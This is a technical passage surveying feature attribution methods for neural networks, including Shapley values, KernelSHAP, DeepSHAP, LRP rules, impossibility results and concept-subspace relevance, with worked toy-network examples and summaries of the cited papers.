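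The uniqueness proof breaks a game into simpler ones. In the simple game for a group T, a coalition earns a fixed amount if it contains all of T, and nothing otherwise. Players outside T are null players and get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so they must split the amount equally. Every game is a sum of such games (some with negative amounts), so additivity determines each player's share. As a result, when a group earns more than its smaller subgroups account for, its members share the surplus equally.

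Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that, instead of using the Shapley value, one could give null players nothing and split the whole payoff equally among everyone else. Only the additivity axiom rules this out. They quote a game theory textbook's description of the axiom as "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

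### Features as players

The players are the input features, and the value of a coalition is the model's output when only the features in that coalition are present, minus its output when all features are absent. Efficiency then means that the features' scores add up to the model's output on the full input minus its output with all features absent, a property called attribution completeness.

With a baseline of zero, the toy network gives v({1}) = f(2, 0) = 2, v({2}) = f(0, 1) = 2 and v({1, 2}) = f(2, 1) = 5. If x1 is included first, it adds 2 and x2 then adds 3. If x2 is included first, it adds 2 and x1 then adds 3. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a score of 2.5.

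Each input alone adds 2 to the output and both together add 5, so the Shapley values split the extra 1 equally. The extra 1 comes from neuron 2, a2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), which lowers the output. Adding x2 when x1 is present raises the output by reducing a2 from 2 to 1, but when x1 is absent, a2 is already zero and x2 can't reduce it. LRP-0 gave x1 a score of 2 and x2 a score of 3, which match their contributions when x1 is added first. In that order, neuron 2's weighted sum never becomes negative, so the network stays linear throughout.

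Sharing a surplus equally can hide differences that seem important. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. If any feature is missing, the expected output is zero, so the whole prediction is surplus and each feature gets f(x)/d. With two inputs of 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and both features get 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. They replaced the usual axioms with three properties. The scores must add up to the prediction, missing features must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes in a way that never reduces what the feature adds. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that symmetry is still needed, contrary to Lundberg and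 Lee's claim that these properties make it redundant. A method that always adds features in the same order satisfies all three properties, but for the product x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) it gives all the credit to whichever feature comes last.

### Choosing a baseline

The axioms apply once v is fixed, but they don't define what it means for a feature to be absent. If the toy network's baseline is (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), x1 gets the whole difference of 1, because x2 has the same value in the input and the baseline.

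Sundararajan and Najmi use the name Baseline Shapley for the version with one fixed baseline, and they see the freedom to choose that baseline as an advantage. For example, an analyst explaining a refused loan can choose a baseline with the applicant's own age. Age then gets a score of zero, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

Another uniqueness theorem concerns the model itself rather than the value function v. Besides linearity, symmetry and a zero score for features the model ignores, it requires that scores don't depend on units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. It also requires monotonicity: if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. Baseline Shapley is the only method that meets all these conditions. If monotonicity is replaced with proportionality, the only method is integrated gradients. Proportionality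 requires scores to be proportional to the inputs when the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the sum of its inputs. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1) with a zero baseline, Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, which matches the inputs' ratio of 5 to 1. I see no obvious reason to insist on monotonicity rather than proportionality, or the reverse.

When no single baseline is the obvious choice, one can use many, such as a sample of the training data. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that one should compute scores for each baseline and then average them. Averaging the baselines first gives the same result for linear models, but not in general. For the toy network with baselines (2, 0) and (0, 2), the averaged scores are 1.75 and 0.25, while the average baseline, (1, 1), gives scores of 1 and 0.

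The scores also depend on whether the values for absent features all come from the same row of the data. Suppose two features are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model computes x1·x2. Its average output is 0.5 over real rows, but 0.25 if each feature is drawn separately. The output at (1, 1) is 1, so the features share 0.5 with real rows and 0.75 with separate draws. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls the version with separate draws joint-marginal and notes that it produces even more impossible combinations of values.

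### Correlated features

The most contested choice is whether the absent features should depend on the present ones. The marginal version, also called interventional, keeps the present features fixed and draws the others from the data regardless. The conditional version draws them only from cases that match the present features. Leaving out the constant that makes v(∅) zero, the two value functions are

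marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

where x_S stands for the actual values of the features in S. The two versions agree if the features are independent.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a simple example where they don't. The model f = x1 ignores x2, but in the data x2 always equals x1. Both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average output is 0.5 and the output at (1, 1) is 1, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the inputs.

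In the marginal version, fixing x2 at 1 doesn't change the distribution of x1, so the expected output stays at 0.5. So x2 gets 0 and x1 gets 0.5. In the conditional version, x1 must be 1 whenever x2 is 1, so fixing x2 at 1 raises the expected output to 1. Whichever feature is fixed first gets 0.5 and the other gets 0, so each feature's score, averaged over the two orders, is 0.25.

A second model, g = 11·x1 − 10·x2, gives the same output as f on every case that can occur, because x1 = x2 throughout the data. This makes it less obvious that a feature the model ignores should get a score of zero.

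| Model | Marginal scores at (1, 1) | Conditional scores at (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f = x1 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| g = 11·x1 − 10·x2 | 5.5 and −5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The marginal scores depend on how the formula behaves even on inputs such as (1, 0) that never occur, whereas the conditional scores depend only on its outputs on real data and so are the same for both formulas.

### The dispute over the two versions

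Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version, which is hard to compute. They approximated it by assuming that features are independent, which gives the marginal version. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal version was the right quantity to compute.

The argument for the marginal version is causal. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the things they represent. To find the effect of one input, one should set it to a value and leave the others alone, as in an experiment. The marginal version does this. Conditioning also changes the other inputs, so it mixes their effects with the effect of the input being studied.

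They supported this with experiments on linear models, taking the correct score to be a feature's weight times its distance from its average. The marginal scores came closer to this than the conditional ones. I don't think this adds much to the argument, because for a linear model that formula is exactly the marginal Shapley value. The experiments therefore measure how far the conditional scores are from the marginal ones, and both sides already agreed that the two differ.

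Sundararajan and Najmi found a more practical problem with conditional scores. They trained a linear model on ten features from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the features, but the conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven. It was also extremely sensitive to sparse data. If none of a patient's measurements occurs elsewhere in the dataset, fixing any one feature leaves only that patient to average over. The first feature added then gets all the credit in every order, so all ten features end up with the same score. One can average over similar patients instead, but then the scores depend on how similar the patients have to be.

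Kumar and colleagues add that conditional scores depend on which redundant features the analyst lists. A feature and its exact copy are like Ann and Bob, because having both is no better than having one. If only Ann had a right-hand glove, she and Cat would get 1/2 each. With Bob in the game, Cat gets 2/3, and Ann and Bob share the remaining 1/3. Listing a copy of a feature can likewise change the score of an unrelated feature, even though the model behaves the same on the data. Two fairness audits of one model could therefore produce different scores if they list different redundant features.

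Their criticism of the marginal version is just as serious. Suppose a dataset includes x1, x2 and an engineered feature x3 = x1·x2. Replacing x3 alone almost always produces an input in which x3 no longer equals x1·x2. The model has learned nothing about such inputs, but its arbitrary behaviour on them still affects the scores. They cite work by Slack and colleagues, who used this weakness to build models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP tests, so that the explanations look fair.

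One possible solution is to use causal knowledge. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), setting a feature also changes the features that it causes. If x1 causes x2 in the copying example, setting x2 doesn't affect x1, and x2 gets zero. If x2 causes x1, both get 0.25. Frye and colleagues' asymmetric Shapley values, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, drop symmetry and count only orders in which causes come before their effects. If x2 causes x1, x2 gets the whole 0.5, although the model never reads it. Both methods require the direction of causation, and reversing it changes the scores in this example.

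*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right version depends on the application. I find this convincing. Finding out whether a model uses a certain feature requires the marginal version. The conditional version may be better for finding out whether a prediction reflects information such as a person's ethnicity, because it can detect influence through a proxy. The marginal version (or a fixed baseline) seems closer to LRP, because LRP also explains the network's computation and doesn't use correlations between features.

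Software packages also differ in whether they use marginal or conditional scores. *shapr* (2025) describes a package for R and Python that offers conditional scores, and warns that marginal ones can mislead when features are highly dependent. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP use the marginal version by default.

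### Sampling orders of arrival

Computing the values exactly takes 2^d evaluations of v for d features, so Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, most methods estimate the values.

The simplest approach is to sample orders at random:

1. Start from the baseline and shuffle the features.
2. Switch the features to their actual values one at a time, running the model after each switch.
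3. Credit each feature with the change in the output, and average the credits over many shuffles.

The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled. Halving the typical error therefore requires four times as many orders.

Some of the axioms hold even with a single sampled order. The credits still telescope, so they add up exactly, and with a fixed baseline, a feature the model ignores still gets zero. Symmetry holds only on average. With one sampled order, x1 and x2 in the toy network score 2 and 3 or 3 and 2, never 2.5 each. If the program draws separate orders for each feature, as in the version Lundberg and Lee describe, the sum is also correct only on average.

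### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It runs the model with various sets of features present and fits a linear function φ_0 + Σ φ_i·z_i to the outputs, where z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. A set with s of the d features gets the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, s)·s·(d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set with one feature has a weight of 0.1, which is 70 times the weight of a set with five. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must match the model exactly in those two cases. This forces the scores to add up to the right total.

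For the toy network, φ_0 is 0 and φ_1 + φ_2 must equal 5. The two single-feature sets have equal weights, and the output is 2 for both. The regression therefore minimises (2 − φ_1)² + (2 − φ_2)², which gives 2.5 for each input.

Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression gives the exact Shapley values if it includes every set. In practice it includes only a sample of the sets, so the individual scores are estimates with some bias as well as random error. Their sum stays exact because the regression fixes it as a constraint, and a later variant removes the bias. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs than sampling orders of the inputs for similar accuracy, but they still used 50,000 samples to explain one small image of a handwritten digit.

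By default, KernelSHAP estimates the marginal value function, and more samples will not bring the estimate closer to the conditional version. If it averages over a background dataset instead of using one baseline, it must also run the model on every background example for each set of features.

### DeepSHAP and TreeSHAP

DeepSHAP avoids sampling by working backwards through the network. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input. For a ReLU, DeepLIFT divides the change in the neuron's output by the change in its weighted sum to get a multiplier. It then combines the multipliers across layers using the chain rule, as is done with derivatives. DeepSHAP uses Shapley values to find the multipliers of small components, such as one that takes the maximum of several numbers.

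In the toy network with a zero baseline, neuron 1's weighted sum and output both rise by 3, and neuron 2's both rise by 1. Both ReLUs have a multiplier of 1. The combined multiplier is 2 − 1 = 1 for x1 and 2 + 1 = 3 for x2, so the scores are 2·1 = 2 and 1·3 = 3. They add up to 5, but they are the LRP-0 scores and not the Shapley values. DeepSHAP looks at the network's activations for (0, 0) and (2, 1), but never for (0, 1), where neuron 2's weighted sum is negative. (Sarpong and Commey describe DeepSHAP as exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline. This example shows that it isn't.)

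Applying Shapley's rule separately to each component also makes the scores depend on how the network is built, even when the function it computes is the same. Sundararajan and Najmi consider x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline. By symmetry, each input should get 1/3. If the network first multiplies x1 by x2, DeepSHAP gives half the credit to x3 and splits the other half between x1 and x2, so the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the network first multiplies x2 by x3, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both sets of scores add up to the correct total of 1, but neither satisfies symmetry.

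TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for decision trees, under its chosen value function, by exploiting the limited number of leaves in each tree. For T trees with up to L leaves and a depth of D, its running time grows in proportion to T·L·D². There is no comparable shortcut for a general neural network.

### The cost for images and long texts

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Chormai and colleagues made Shapley sampling practical by grouping them into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. They used 25 random orders and replaced absent patches with uniform grey. Each order takes 196 model runs, so one explanation needs about 4,900 forward passes, compared with about 1.25 million if every pixel were a player. LRP needs one forward and one backward pass, and in their implementations the extra work for its rules was at most about ten times the original computation. When they compared attribution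 methods on 5,000 images, they ran Shapley sampling on only 500.

The 4,900 passes give only an estimate of each patch's score. With 25 orders, the standard error of that estimate is one fifth of the standard deviation of the patch's contribution across orders. Halving the error would take 100 orders and 19,600 passes.

Long texts are even harder to score. With 25 orders and one player per token, a 2,000-token document needs 50,000 passes, which take almost 14 hours at one second each. A longer document needs more passes, and each pass takes longer. Treating sentences or paragraphs as players reduces the number of passes, as using patches does for images.

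But if Ann and Bob are grouped into a single player, that player and Cat get 1/2 each, whereas Ann and Bob got only 1/3 in total as separate players. The score of a patch or a sentence is therefore not always the sum of the scores that its pixels or words would have received separately.

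## Why do two complete attributions disagree, and what does completeness prove?

For the input (2, 1), the toy network outputs 5. Three of the methods described so far divide that 5 in three different ways:

| Method | x1 | x2 | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP-0 | 2 | 3 | x2 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 3.33 | 1.67 | x1 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 2.5 | 2.5 | tie |

All three attributions are complete, so we can't use completeness to choose between their rankings. Completeness is a single equation, φ_1 + φ_2 = 5, with two unknowns. Any pair (t, 5 − t) solves it, including (100, −95). If the features are 196 image patches, 195 of the scores can take any values, as long as the last one makes up the difference.

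When the scores should sum to the logit but don't, the method has failed to account for part of the computation. This happened in vision transformers with unhandled normalisation layers, where the scores summed to zero. A correct total is less informative, because it rules out a net loss but not errors that cancel.

### Two causes of disagreement

LRP-0 and the Shapley values differ because neuron 2 switches off when x1 is absent. The Shapley values include that case, while LRP-0 redistributes the prediction using only the forward pass on (2, 1), where neuron 2 was on.

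If we remove the ReLU from neuron 2, the output at (2, 1) is still 5, but the network now computes x1 + 3·x2 whichever inputs are absent. The Shapley values become 2 and 3, the same as the LRP-0 scores. The αβ-rule uses the same activations as LRP-0 but still gives 3.33 and 1.67, because it discards neuron 2's negative contribution.

### Additive attributions as a class

Lundberg and Lee grouped LRP with SHAP, DeepLIFT and LIME, which fits a linear model to a network's outputs on altered inputs. They call these additive feature attribution methods, each of which explains a prediction with a linear function of the form KernelSHAP fits, g(z) = φ_0 + Σ φ_i·z_i. They include LRP because, they argue, it is equivalent to DeepLIFT with all reference activations set to zero. This equivalence holds for LRP-0 but not for the αβ-rule.

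A method can easily belong to this class, because any list of scores defines such a function. The methods differ in how well g matches the network when features are missing. The toy network outputs 2 for x1 alone and 2 for x2 alone. The LRP-0 scores predict 2 and 3, and the Shapley values predict 2.5 and 2.5.

Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem singles out Shapley values within the class, so LRP-0 must violate one of its conditions. It violates the one they call consistency: a feature's score must not fall if the feature never adds less than before. Suppose two networks give the same output for every coalition. The condition then applies in both directions, so each feature must have the same score in both networks. Compare the toy network with this one:

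- a1 = ReLU(1.5·x1 + 2·x2)
- a2 = ReLU(x1 − 3·x2)
- y = a1 − 0.5·a2

Both networks output 0, 2, 2 and 5 for the inputs (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), so both have Shapley values of 2.5 and 2.5. LRP-0 gives 2 and 3 for the toy network, but 3 and 2 for this one.

This doesn't obviously count against LRP-0. Near (2, 1), the toy network's output increases at a rate of 3 per unit of x2, and the other network's at a rate of 2. LRP-0 reflects this difference, but Shapley values with a zero baseline can't, because they use only the networks' outputs at the four inputs above.

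### What a score implies about nearby inputs

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. For example, would a higher income help this loan application? Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of complete attributions can't reliably answer such questions. Their theorem concerns methods with two properties:

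- **Complete:** the scores sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], where X comes from a baseline distribution.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of functions f_j(x_j) of one feature each, then feature j gets the score it would get if f_j were the whole model.

The marginal version of SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients under mild conditions on the model.

The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, feature j can take values outside the range x_j ± δ that the user is asking about, and the baseline distribution puts some probability on those values. Second, for any behaviour within the range, the class of possible models contains the models that behave that way there and continue in two linear pieces outside. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

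Now suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has, such as rising or falling with feature j, and sees only the scores. The specificity of the user's test is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, of recognising it correctly. The sensitivity is the same for the second behaviour. For every possible test,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip achieves equality, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

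The proof uses completeness directly. Linearity reduces the problem to a function of one feature, and completeness then fixes that feature's score at f_j(x_j) minus the average baseline output. The slope near x_j doesn't appear in this formula. As an example, take three functions of one input with f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 2. Each is a straight line from zero up to x = 1.5, and then behaves as follows:

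| Behaviour from 1.5 to 2.5 | Complete score at x = 2 | LRP-0 score | Kept by biases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rises, f = x | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| flat, f = 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| falls, f = 4 − x | 2 | −2 | 4 |

LRP-0 gives different scores to the three functions because it isn't complete when neurons have biases. It scores the input as the slope times the input and assigns the rest of the output to the biases. Without biases, LRP-0 is complete relative to a zero baseline, but the second assumption fails because a ReLU network with one input and no biases is a straight line on each side of zero. If such a network outputs 2 at x = 2, it must be rising there. The αβ-rule is not linear in the theorem's sense, since it gave scores of 3.33 and 1.67 for the sum x1 + 3·x2.

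The theorem therefore covers neither rule, but that doesn't make them reliable. LRP-0 has the gradient's limitations and gives no information about larger changes. The αβ-rule can even give the wrong sign for the effect of a small change. If we change neuron 2 of the toy network to ReLU(x1 + 3·x2), the output near (2, 1) is x1 − x2. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule gives x2 a score of +1/3, although raising x2 lowers the output.

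Bilodeau and colleagues address the possible objection that the models in the proof are contrived by giving an average-case result for simple models of the form a·x^n − x, where a is normally distributed. Under certain baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at x = 1 more than a quarter of the time.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. For 20 examples per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. The image experiments scored single pixels, so the results may not apply well to scores for patches.

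They recommend querying the model directly instead. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 when the feature moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, five random queries are enough to detect it with 92% probability. For ten features at once, it takes about 20,000 queries.

Correlated features cause a separate problem. If x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, the models f = x1 and f = x2 make the same predictions, and training could produce either. A ranking that reflects the model puts x1 first for f = x1 and x2 first for f = x2. A ranking that is the same for both models is wrong about one of them, unless it ranks the features equally. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general theorem of this kind, checked in the proof assistant Lean. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that a single group of correlated features is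 enough to make standard attributions fail on very simple functions, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

### Counterexamples to Shapley scores

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with logical explanations. They look for sets of features that guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and keep only the minimal sets, from which nothing can be removed. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise. (This has nothing to do with relevance in LRP.)

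One of their examples has three binary features and Shapley values of −0.417, −0.042 and 0.083 at the input (0, 0, 1). The function "x1 and (x2 or x3)" produces these scores if all inputs are equally likely. Since x1 = 0 guarantees an output of 0, only feature 1 is relevant, yet features 2 and 3 get non-zero scores.

In a more troubling example with four features, the minimal sets at (0, 0, 1, 1) are {1, 2} and {2, 4}. The Shapley values, calculated from the function's truth table, are −0.125, −0.333, 0.083 and 0. Feature 4 gets zero even though it helps to guarantee the prediction, while the irrelevant feature 3 gets 0.083. The scores still sum to −0.375, the output minus the average output, as completeness requires. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three, depending on the type of failure.

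*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the objection that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. It answers that, whatever the scores measure, giving a crucial feature a score of zero will mislead the people who use them.

Both sides are partly right. In the first example, if x1 is still unknown, learning that x3 = 1 raises the average output from 0.375 to 0.5, and feature 3's score reflects this. As in the toy network, Shapley values count cases in which another feature is absent. But a feature with a score of zero can still play a part in the prediction, as feature 4 does.

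The axioms work with any value function, so a different one can correct the problem. Suppose a coalition has value 1 if its features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. Irrelevant features are then null players and always get zero. In the four-feature example, a coalition has value 1 if it contains feature 2 and at least one of features 1 and 4. This is the glove game again, with feature 2 as Cat, so the scores are 1/6, 2/3, 0 and 1/6. They sum to 1 rather than to the change in the output, so they divide credit for guaranteeing the prediction rather than the prediction itself. Checking whether a set of features guarantees the prediction may also be impractical for a large network.

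### LRP rules that ignore later layers

The αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 has a problem that checking completeness can't reveal. In the toy network, it ranks x1 first for any output weights that give a positive output. Neuron 1 passes two thirds of its relevance to x1 and one third to x2, and neuron 2 passes all of its relevance to x1, so x1 gets at least two thirds of the total however the relevance is split between the hidden neurons. With LRP-0, neuron 2 passes 2 times its relevance to x1 and −1 times its relevance to x2, so changing the output weights can reverse the order.

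The effect gets stronger in deeper networks. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) describe each backward step as multiplication by a matrix, which has no negative entries under this rule. They proved that, under mild conditions, a product of such matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix as the number of layers grows. A rank-1 matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the later layers can then change only the scale or sign of the map, even though they determine which class the network predicts.

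Their experiments used 200 images with the classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For one image, the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. To measure convergence, they started the backward pass from two random vectors and compared the results at the input. For most of the rules they tested, including the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1, the results pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. LRP-0 and DeepLIFT did not converge. Using LRP-0 for the final layers and an αβ-rule for the rest helped on VGG-16, but later layers could still only brighten or darken whole regions of the map.

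Sixt and colleagues also ran a sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. It replaces the network's weights with random values, starting from the last layer, and measures how much the maps change. The converging methods produced similar maps even after several layers had random weights.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues defend LRP, which Binder and four of the other researchers helped to invent. The first of their two main arguments is that a method that outputs random pixels gets an excellent score in this test, because the usual measure of similarity between maps is lowest when the maps are uncorrelated. This could explain why noisy gradient maps pass.

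The second argument is that the maps should stay partly the same after randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't use it, whatever their weights. Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. If one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a neuron in the next layer. In networks with skip connections, even the output may hardly change. When the researchers randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were strongly correlated.

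They conclude that the test can show whether a method responds to the weights at all, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass. This seems right, but randomisation can't explain the finding about the cat and the spaniel, because in that comparison the network keeps its trained weights and only the class changes.

The same insensitivity can look like an advantage. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* proves a limit on how much an αβ-rule can amplify relevance. The limit depends on the layers' sizes but not their weights, and the paper describes this as robustness.

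*Playing the Network Backward* offers a newer reply, based on its description of the backward pass as a game. It compares the paths that relevance takes through two networks, using a distance that is 0 if the paths have the same probabilities and 1 if the networks share no paths. The distance rose sharply once one layer was randomised, and stayed near the level for fully random networks. However, the αβ-rule's maps for a vision transformer still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals after full randomisation, the highest of any method tested. So the backward pass depends on the trained weights, but adding up the paths into a map loses much of that information. The paper acknowledges that the maps, which are what users see, still fail the test.

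### Leave-one-out scores in transformers

The simplest way to test a feature's importance is to remove it and record how far the output falls. For a linear model, this leave-one-out score equals the LRP-0 score. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, studied how far the two diverge in BERT, a language model with 12 layers. They fine-tuned it to classify film reviews from two datasets, SST and IMDB, and masked one token at a time. They then computed the correlation between the resulting changes in the logit and the scores from each method:

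| Method | SST (short texts) | IMDB (long texts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout (multiplies attention weights across layers) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Conservative propagation | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Of the two LRP methods, only AttnLRP sends relevance back through the softmax. You et al. conclude that its softmax rule is a major source of error, at least on SST. When they switched the rule off in one layer at a time, the correlation improved most for the middle and later layers.

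One suggested reason is that softmax gives every token some weight, even when the input scores carry no information, and LRP then spreads relevance over those tokens. Another is that the LRP rule's linear approximation can be far off when removing a token substantially changes the attention pattern.

AttnLRP's rule for products causes another error. It splits relevance equally between two factors at a time, so the scores for a longer product depend on how the factors are grouped. For 2·3·4 = 24, (2·3)·4 gives scores of 6, 6 and 12, while 2·(3·4) gives 12, 6 and 6. Both sum to 24. The leave-one-out score is 24 for every factor, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

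To test this in a trained model, You et al. built two image classifiers with the same weights and a simplified attention layer without softmax. Both computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other and almost none with leave-one-out (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave both classifiers identical scores, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. Giving equivalent networks the same scores therefore doesn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out either.

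A low correlation with leave-one-out does not prove that an attribution is wrong. Masking a token can produce text unlike anything in the training data, and removing one feature at a time misses redundancy. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", deleting either word may barely change the prediction, just as Ann and Bob each score zero in the glove game because the other still has a right-hand glove. In the study's removal tests, which delete many tokens in order of importance, both versions of LRP did better than leave-one-out on both datasets, though only slightly on SST.

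## How is a prediction divided among concept subspaces?

Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), the method behind the police-van example, first searches a hidden layer's activations for subspaces, then uses linear algebra to split the logit among them. The scores add up to the right total whichever subspaces are used, so the meaning of the explanation has to come from the search.

### Finding the subspaces

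Vielhaben and colleagues apply MCD to the last hidden layer of image classifiers such as ResNet-50. For each photograph, this layer produces a grid of feature vectors, typically 7 × 7, with 2,048 numbers in each vector. Each vector describes roughly the corresponding part of the photograph. The network averages these vectors and takes the dot product of the average with each class's weight vector.

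The search has four steps:

1. Run the network on a set of images, such as training photographs of one class, and collect a random sample of feature vectors.
2. Group the vectors by sparse subspace clustering, which looks for vectors that lie in a common subspace.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to each group. PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, and the leading ones form a basis for the group's concept subspace.
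4. Add the orthogonal complement of all the concepts together as one more subspace.

The clustering step relies on the fact that a vector is easiest to build from others in its own subspace. The points (1, 1), (5, 5), (1, −1) and (4, −4) lie on two lines through the origin. One other point is enough to build (5, 5), since it equals 5·(1, 1), and the points on the other line are no help. For each feature vector φ_i, the algorithm looks for coefficients such that

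φ_i ≈ Σ_j r_ij·φ_j, with r_ii = 0 and most of the other coefficients also zero.

It then links vectors i and j with strength |r_ij| + |r_ji| and cuts the graph into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. K-means clustering, which groups points by distance, would put (1, 1) with the points on the other line, because (1, 1) is closer to (1, −1) than to (5, 5).

A heuristic estimates how many dimensions each group occupies, so the user doesn't have to fix the dimension of each concept in advance. For a ResNet-50 with an updated training recipe, the average was 44. The user must still choose the number of concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues usually added concepts until η, their completeness score, reached 0.5.

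### From subspaces to relevances

The basis vectors of the concept subspaces and of the complement together form a basis for the whole activation space, so any feature vector φ can be written in exactly one way as a sum of pieces φ^l, one from each subspace. Solving a system of linear equations gives the coefficients of φ in this combined basis, and each φ^l is the sum of the terms that belong to its subspace.

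Now let φ be the average over the grid, w the class's weight vector and b its bias. The logit is φ·w + b, so

logit − b = φ·w = (Σ_l φ^l)·w = Σ_l φ^l·w.

The relevance of concept l is its term in this sum, r^l = φ^l·w. No concept receives the bias.

For the pieces to be unique, no subspace can contain a non-zero vector that is a sum of vectors from the others. Vielhaben and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that any two subspaces share only the zero vector. In the toy network's hidden layer, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) satisfy this weaker condition, but the activation vector (3, 1) equals both 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) and 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1). The first sum gives the three directions relevances of 6, −1 and 0, and the second gives them 4, 0 and 1. The stronger condition is probably easy to meet in practice, because about five concepts with 44 dimensions each take up only about a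 tenth of the 2,048 dimensions.

Applying the formula at each grid location before averaging gives a heatmap for each concept, r^l_xy = φ^l_xy·w, whose average over the grid is r^l. MCD thus divides a logit by both concept and location. The heatmaps are meaningful only if each feature vector mostly reflects its own part of the image. Convolutional networks have this property by design, and vision transformers tend to acquire it in training.

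A second kind of map, which Vielhaben and colleagues call a concept activation map, shows the length |φ^l_xy| of each piece and leaves out the class weights. They use it to find the images in which a concept is strongest, and a person then names the concept by looking at those images.

The two maps can differ a lot when a concept has several dimensions. For example, we can treat the toy network's whole hidden layer as one concept. The inputs (2, 1) and (2, −1) give the activation vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3). Both vectors have a length of about 3.16, so the concept is equally active in both cases, but its relevance is 5 for the first input and −1 for the second. This can't happen with a one-dimensional concept, because its relevance is always the same multiple of its coefficient.

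*Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders* (Puścian, 2026) gives a real example from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. Puścian trained a linear classifier on the model's patch vectors to detect vehicles. In one photograph, one concept's activation map covered the bicycle, but the evidence for "vehicle" came from another concept, which covered the rider and the ground.

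Across their test images, Vielhaben and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between the activation maps and the positive parts of the relevance maps. They count this as a sanity check, but it is a weak one because some correlation follows from the definition of relevance, which is the length of the piece multiplied by the length of w and the cosine of the angle between them.

### A concept's score depends on the other concepts

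In the toy network, the relevance of (1, 1) has already changed once with its partner. Two more partners show how far it can move:

| Second concept | Relevance of (1, 1) | Relevance of the second concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 2 |
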